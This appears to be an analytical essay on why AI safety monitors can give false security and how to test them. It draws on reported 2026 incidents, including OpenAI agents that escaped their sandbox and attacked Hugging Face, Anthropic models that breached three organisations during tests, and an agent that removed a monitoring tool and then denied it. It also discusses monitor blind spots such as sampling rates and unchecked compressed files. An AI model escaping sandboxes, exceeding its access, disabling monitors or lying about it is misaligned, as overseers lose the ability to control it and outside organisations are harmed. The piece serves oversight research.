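The attack on Hugging Face took place largely over a weekend. The company has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day. Its weekend response may therefore have been slower before, but Hugging Face doesn't say that it had reduced staffing because its monitors were usually quiet. Its AI-assisted detection was late but seems to have been useful, because it did find the intrusion, and without it the company might have learned of the attack only when OpenAI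 called on 20 July.

The breaches by Anthropic's models went undetected for much longer. Anthropic began its review about 12 to 16 weeks after the earliest breach, once it had learned of OpenAI's disclosure. PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (2026) reports that the company examined more than 141,000 test runs. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler puts the number at 141,006, six of which were affected.

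So few runs were affected that someone who read 1,000 at random would have had only about a 4% chance of seeing an affected one, and would have needed to read about 15,400 for an even chance. If Anthropic had checked a small sample and found nothing, it would still have had little reason to believe that its tests were isolated. The published dates don't show whether it made such a check.

An outside partner supplied the test environment. Anthropic says that it is approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone", which implies that the responsibility was shared. When two organisations share responsibility, each may assume that the other has checked the network, so neither checks it. The statement doesn't establish that this happened here.

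State of AI's *Anthropic Says Claude Models Breached Three Organizations During Cybersecurity Tests* reports that two of the three organisations hadn't noticed the breaches. They presumably didn't know about the tests, so Anthropic's monitoring can't have made them less careful. They could have relied too much on their own security systems, but to show this, investigators would need to know what those systems reported and which other checks the organisations had stopped making.

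## How can false security be tested for and reduced?

A company can test whether its monitor creates false security by staging harmless leaks, recording who finds them and when, and comparing teams that have the monitor with teams that don't. The results also help the company choose a remedy. Hiring more people to review alarms, for example, won't help catch leaks in compressed files if the monitor can't read those files.

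### Simulated events with a known onset

In the database example, a tester could plant invented customer records and have an agent copy them to a server that the company controls. She chooses when the copying starts, so she knows the start time to the minute. She then reports the share of simulated leaks that someone stopped before the deadline and the number of false alarms over the same period.

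The leaks should start at random times, including nights and weekends, and vary in speed and method. If they all use methods that the monitor recognises, the test can't reveal the methods that the monitor consistently misses. Each test should also run until somebody cuts off the agent, not stop when an alarm sounds. OpenAI's monitoring raised a correct alert two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, but staff let the agents carry on.

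A test with few trials can't rule out a high miss rate. If the company stops all ten simulated leaks in time, its true miss rate could still be as high as 26%, at the usual 95% confidence level. The upper limit falls to about 10% if it stops 30 out of 30, and to about 1% if it stops 300 out of 300. These limits apply only to leaks that resemble the simulated ones.

Recorded incidents can test a monitor more realistically than invented ones. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists recorded incidents and simulated attacks among the company's tests of its monitoring. In one test, OpenAI replayed the agents' activity from the Hugging Face incident with its new safeguards in place. The system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their sandbox and more than 30 hours before the breach, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety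 checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*.

The replay's result depends on which escape counts as the start. In OpenAI's timeline, agents reached the internet 76 hours before Hugging Face's server first disclosed secrets. The replay may count from a later step, such as an agent's takeover of the virtual machine around its sandbox on 9 July. If so, the alert could have come almost two days after the first internet access. OpenAI had also improved its monitors with the benefit of hindsight, according to *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026). A replay also can't show what the responders would have decided.

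An incident in September 2026 is better evidence because OpenAI couldn't have tuned its monitoring to that event in advance. A model in training got onto the live internet. The monitoring flagged the breach within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, as The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments* reports. One fast detection doesn't show how often the monitoring would be this fast.

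Companies can also look for misses in ordinary activity. OpenAI sends a random 5% of the activity that its first layer of monitoring clears for further review, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents From Taking Unauthorised*. Suppose the first layer clears 100,000 stretches of activity in a week, and the review finds real problems in three of the 5,000 it covers. The first layer probably missed about 60 in total. The sample helps estimate the number of misses but offers little protection, since each miss has only a 1 in 20 chance of being reviewed. The next layer is itself an AI model, so it may miss some of the same problems as the first.

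### Comparing teams with and without the detector

A log of alarms can't show whether people have relaxed. If the monitors at two companies have both been silent for six months, their alarm logs are identical, even if an engineer at one company still reviews the traffic every morning and the engineer at the other has stopped. Even after a leak, the log shows when the alarm went off but not when an engineer would have found the leak without a monitor. In the harm condition, alarm records help estimate *p*, the share of events that the detector catches at onset, but contain no information about *a* or *b*, people's rates of discovery without and with the detector.

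Comparing teams with and without the monitor can supply those rates. A company with 40 database teams could give the monitor to 20 of them at random, or introduce it to five teams a month in random order until all of them have it. The staggered version lets researchers compare each team before and after it gets the monitor, while the teams still waiting show what would have changed without it.

In both groups, researchers should measure how often people open the traffic log, how long they spend on it, and how many leaks staff or customers discover. They should also record how much access each team gives its agents, because a team may take more risk once it has a monitor.

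Simulated leaks are most informative when testers hide the planted records from the monitor, so that only people can find them. In the worked example with a three-hour deadline, people would find 78% of these leaks in time without a monitor, and 26% once they had one and relaxed. Researchers would have an 80% chance of detecting a gap that large with fewer than 20 simulated leaks in each group. They would need about 560 in each group to detect the fall in overall performance, from 77.7% to 70.4%. Both figures assume that results are independent, so a trial in which each team faces several leaks would need more leaks in total.

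Simulated leaks take up responders' time and may lead them to assume that a real alarm is another drill. If staff expect a test every week, they may also stay more watchful than usual, which would hide the effect the researchers want to measure.

Withholding a monitor would be wrong when good evidence shows that it prevents serious harm and the people at risk have no comparable protection. Consent matters too, because a company can accept a risk to its own test data, but its customers and the outside organisations that an escaped agent might attack haven't agreed to join a control group. In such cases, researchers can give every team the monitor and test it with simulated leaks, or compare two versions of it. If the company can equip only five teams a month, choosing their order at random doesn't reduce the number of teams protected at any time.

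Researchers can also run a monitor with its alerts hidden from staff, as one hospital study did with a sepsis model. This measures the monitor's accuracy, but it can't show whether the monitor makes staff relax, because they never see it at work. The researchers would need to decide beforehand what to do if a hidden alert pointed to a real emergency.

### What each remedy costs

Holding irreversible actions until a check has cleared them is the surest way to prevent harm that the check can recognise. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a new classifier for tests of its models. If a model tries to break out of the test environment or unexpectedly gets internet access, the classifier blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic had previously monitored some high-risk tests in real time, but generally reviewed only a sample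 of the records afterwards.

Monitors that interrupt tasks can also disrupt legitimate work. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) warns that safety checks on the GPT-6 Astra model may slow, pause or stop harmless tasks, including work to defend computer systems. When the monitor pauses a task in ChatGPT or Codex, the user may be able to review the action and continue. In software that uses the model through OpenAI's API, the task stops.

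Independent reporting routes need staff even when they rarely produce anything. *Deployment Corrections* imagines an AI company whose security team learns from journalists that its model is helping a campaign to destabilise a small country. Nobody would act on that news if the company had assigned everyone to its own alerts. Employees can be an independent route too. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI began writing rules for how staff should report misbehaviour they observe in models, which teams must respond, and who may stop the work. Staff will spend time on reports that turn out to be harmless, and a manager may find their salaries hard to justify after a quiet year.

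A monitor's display should show when the last check ran and what the monitor did not check, because a lack of alerts is no evidence about activity the monitor never examined. Before July 2026, OpenAI's monitoring of models' reasoning did not cover the tests that led to the attack. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports a similar gap at Anthropic, whose filters against help with biological weapons did not run on contractors' chats from May 2025 to April 2026.

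The display needs a source that the agent can't alter. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra agent removed monitor, then lied* summarises an incident, reported by The Verge, in which an Astra agent removed a monitoring tool from a user's code and then denied it. A timestamp from the monitor itself would have shown that the checks had stopped. Someone has to keep the list of gaps up to date, and the company has to protect it because an attacker could use it as a guide.

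Closing the gaps in monitoring takes extra computing. OpenAI now requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning and all tests in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models, though this varies a lot between tasks.

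Time limits for human review work best when they specify what happens if the reviewer can't decide. After the most serious alerts, OpenAI now expects responders to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This rule might not have covered the alert in June, which came from a network security tool rather than the system that monitors models' reasoning. OpenAI is also building a way to end a test automatically if nobody answers an alert.

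These limits start after onset. OpenAI's 30-minute goal for alerts runs from when its monitoring surfaces a concern, and the reviewers' 30 minutes start after the alert. NDTV Profit reports that the company is moving towards checks at least every 30 minutes for some kinds of activity. If the first check catches the problem and every stage takes its full 30 minutes, the activity stops 90 minutes after onset. That would meet the database leak's two-hour deadline but miss a one-hour deadline. A stricter limit would interrupt more harmless work while reviewers are still unsure.

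After each incident it discovers, a company should search its past records for similar ones. If an engineer learns that an agent hid a leak by compressing files, she can look for compressed files in old logs and perhaps stop another ongoing leak. She can also correct the monitor's score, which counted the days of those earlier leaks as uneventful. When Anthropic searched the records of its recent internal tests, it found no case of a model breaking through its sandbox tooling to reach outside systems. It did find faulty settings that models had used, though this had not compromised any outside system.

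Searching past records requires storage, computing power and people to judge the results, and keeping those records can intrude on users' privacy. Reviewers can also make mistakes. Anthropic found that reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings about flawed training environments as false alarms, which left those environments in use for longer. The company is tightening its criteria for dismissing a warning.

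The last remedy is to give agents wider permissions only once there is evidence that the company would detect misuse in time. Even if a monitor catches all 30 of 30 simulated leaks, its true miss rate could still be nearly 10%, so a tenfold rise in real leaks could cancel its whole benefit. According to The Vanguard USA, three US government bodies issued voluntary guidance in October 2026 recommending that operators test and attack their own control measures before deploying them.

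Waiting for evidence that safeguards work delays useful work. OpenAI paused some training for two weeks after the July attack, and did not restart a larger run until 28 August, once it had put new safety and security requirements in place. Installing safeguards is weaker evidence of security than showing that they catch escapes in time. A model reached the internet again in September, and although monitoring detected it quickly, OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models for 11 days. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes how the company later used its strongest models to look for ways to escape the training environment.

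Good behaviour in a test of the model is also weaker evidence than timely detection. OpenAI gave models a very hard task and the chance to attack nearby systems instead of solving it. GPT-5.6 Sol attempted an attack 56% of the time and Astra never did. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability in other settings. Anthropic's audits before release, for example, gave no warning of the behaviour behind its own incidents. The company has since added a test in which a model can't solve the task without exceeding its instructions.

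### Which remedy removes the harm?

The small model can show which remedy would help in a particular case. The worked example had *a* = 0.5, *b* = 0.1 and *p* = 0.6, with a late alarm at 12 hours. With a three-hour deadline, the lost vigilance, (*a* − *b*)*D*, is 1.2, which exceeds the allowance, ln(1/(1 − *p*)), of 0.916. The detector therefore does harm if its late alarm comes after the deadline.

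| Remedy | Lost vigilance | Allowance | Leaks found within three hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| No detector | – | – | 77.7% |
| Detector with no remedy | 1.2 | 0.916 | 70.4% |
| Staffed manual review raises *b* to 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.916 | 83.7% |
| Screening before execution raises *p* to 75% | 1.2 | 1.386 | 81.5% |
| Review time limit brings the late alarm forward to 4 hours | 1.2 | 0.916 | 70.4% |
| Review time limit brings the late alarm forward to 2.5 hours | Condition no longer applies | Condition no longer applies | 100% |

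Raising only *b*, from 0.1 to 0.3, removes the harm, although the engineers still look less than they did before the company had a detector. Screening also removes the harm, even though the engineers don't become more vigilant. Making the late alarm eight hours earlier doesn't help with these leaks, because it still comes after the deadline. The earlier alarm would help if the company also faced leaks with six-hour deadlines, because the detector would then always catch those in time.

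A partial delay can increase the share of leaks found in time while making the detector's disadvantage larger. Suppose the company quarantines exported files for an extra three hours before they leave, which extends the deadline from three hours to six. The share of leaks found in time rises from 70.4% to 78.0%, so the quarantine is worthwhile. But fully watchful engineers with no detector would have found 95.0% within six hours, so the gap between the two has grown. The quarantine would have to extend the deadline to 12 hours for the late alarm to close that gap.

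### When does a reporting clock start?

Laws that require companies to report AI incidents could encourage faster detection, but only if late detection counts against a company. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, as enacted in 2025, gives a developer 15 days from discovering a critical safety incident to report it, or 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

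In the European Union, Article 55 of the AI Act requires companies whose general-purpose models pose systemic risk to report serious incidents without undue delay, as The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* explains. A voluntary EU code of practice from 2025 adds deadlines in days, counted from when a company becomes aware of its model's involvement. The fixed deadlines in both places therefore run from when a company discovers an incident rather than when the incident begins.

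If companies must report a leak within 15 days of discovering it, a company that discovers a leak within an hour but takes 16 days to report it is late. A company that overlooks a similar leak for three months and reports it the day after discovering it is on time, even though its customers were in danger for much longer.

Anthropic's earliest breach went undetected for roughly three months, according to a letter from Rep. Casar's office in the US House of Representatives. A 15-day clock starting with Anthropic's review on 23 July would have left out those months. It would have run until 7 August, so the account Anthropic published on 30 July was within the limit. These breaches may or may not have met either law's definition of a reportable incident.

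A reporting deadline that starts at discovery can also discourage a company from searching its records, since it doesn't have to report incidents it never finds. But the deadline can't easily start when the incident begins, because a company can't report an incident it doesn't know about, and investigators may need weeks to establish when it began. A regulator could keep the deadline tied to discovery and require companies to report when the incident began, when the first signal appeared, when they discovered it and what checks they made in between. It could then penalise inadequate monitoring separately from late reporting. The Next Web reports that Clem Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, wants the law to make companies publish records of what their agents did. Such records would help outsiders establish when an incident began.

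The EU duty also has a gap, because it applies only after a company has placed a model on the market. OpenAI says that an internal research model drove most of the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which sets out how the company assesses risks under the California and EU laws, covers internal models in some cases where the risk comes from evading oversight.

A US Senate bill introduced in September 2026 would give the Pentagon's largest AI suppliers 72 hours to report security incidents that pose an acute risk to national security, according to The Vanguard USA. It isn't law. Such a short limit would speed up reporting, but it would not push suppliers to detect incidents sooner if the 72 hours began at discovery.

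### Do warnings make people ignore a monitor?

Telling people about a monitor's limits could make them distrust its alarms as well as its silence, and people often give good alarms too little weight already. If an engineer reads "this monitor misses 40% of leaks" every morning, she may stop hurrying when it finds one.

The worked example shows how much distrust would undo the benefit of a warning. Suppose the warning raises the engineers' own rate of discovery from 0.1 to 0.3 per hour but also makes them ignore some of the alarms at onset. With a three-hour deadline, the company is better off than with an unexplained monitor if the engineers ignore fewer than about 55% of those alarms, and better off than with no monitor if they ignore fewer than about 25%.

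Some evidence suggests that people can treat silence and alarms differently. In the gauge experiment by Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, students who knew their alarm missed many failures still responded quickly when it sounded. It gave no false alarms, though, and people might stop trusting the alarms of a monitor that gave many false ones.

Clear information about uncertainty may even make people more willing to use a system. Stanford HAI's *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI* (2026) reports that physicians are more likely to consider an AI model's output when it comes with clear confidence information, and trust the model far less when it doesn't. The brief describes a tool that compares the answer from AI software for detecting brain bleeds on scans with those of five other models, and treats disagreement as a sign of low confidence. This shows radiologists which scans need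 a closer look, unlike a general warning that applies to every scan.

If all six models in the radiology tool overlook the same unusual bleed, the tool will show the radiologist high confidence in a wrong answer because the models agree. Radiologists may also be willing to use an output without using it correctly.

The wording of a warning probably matters. "No alarm by 10:00, compressed files not checked, treat any alarm as real" tells the engineer where to look and gives her no reason to ignore an alarm. A company could test this by showing different wordings to randomly chosen teams and staging simulated leaks, some that the monitor can detect and some that it can't. The detectable leaks would show how quickly people respond to an alarm, and the others would show how well they look without one.
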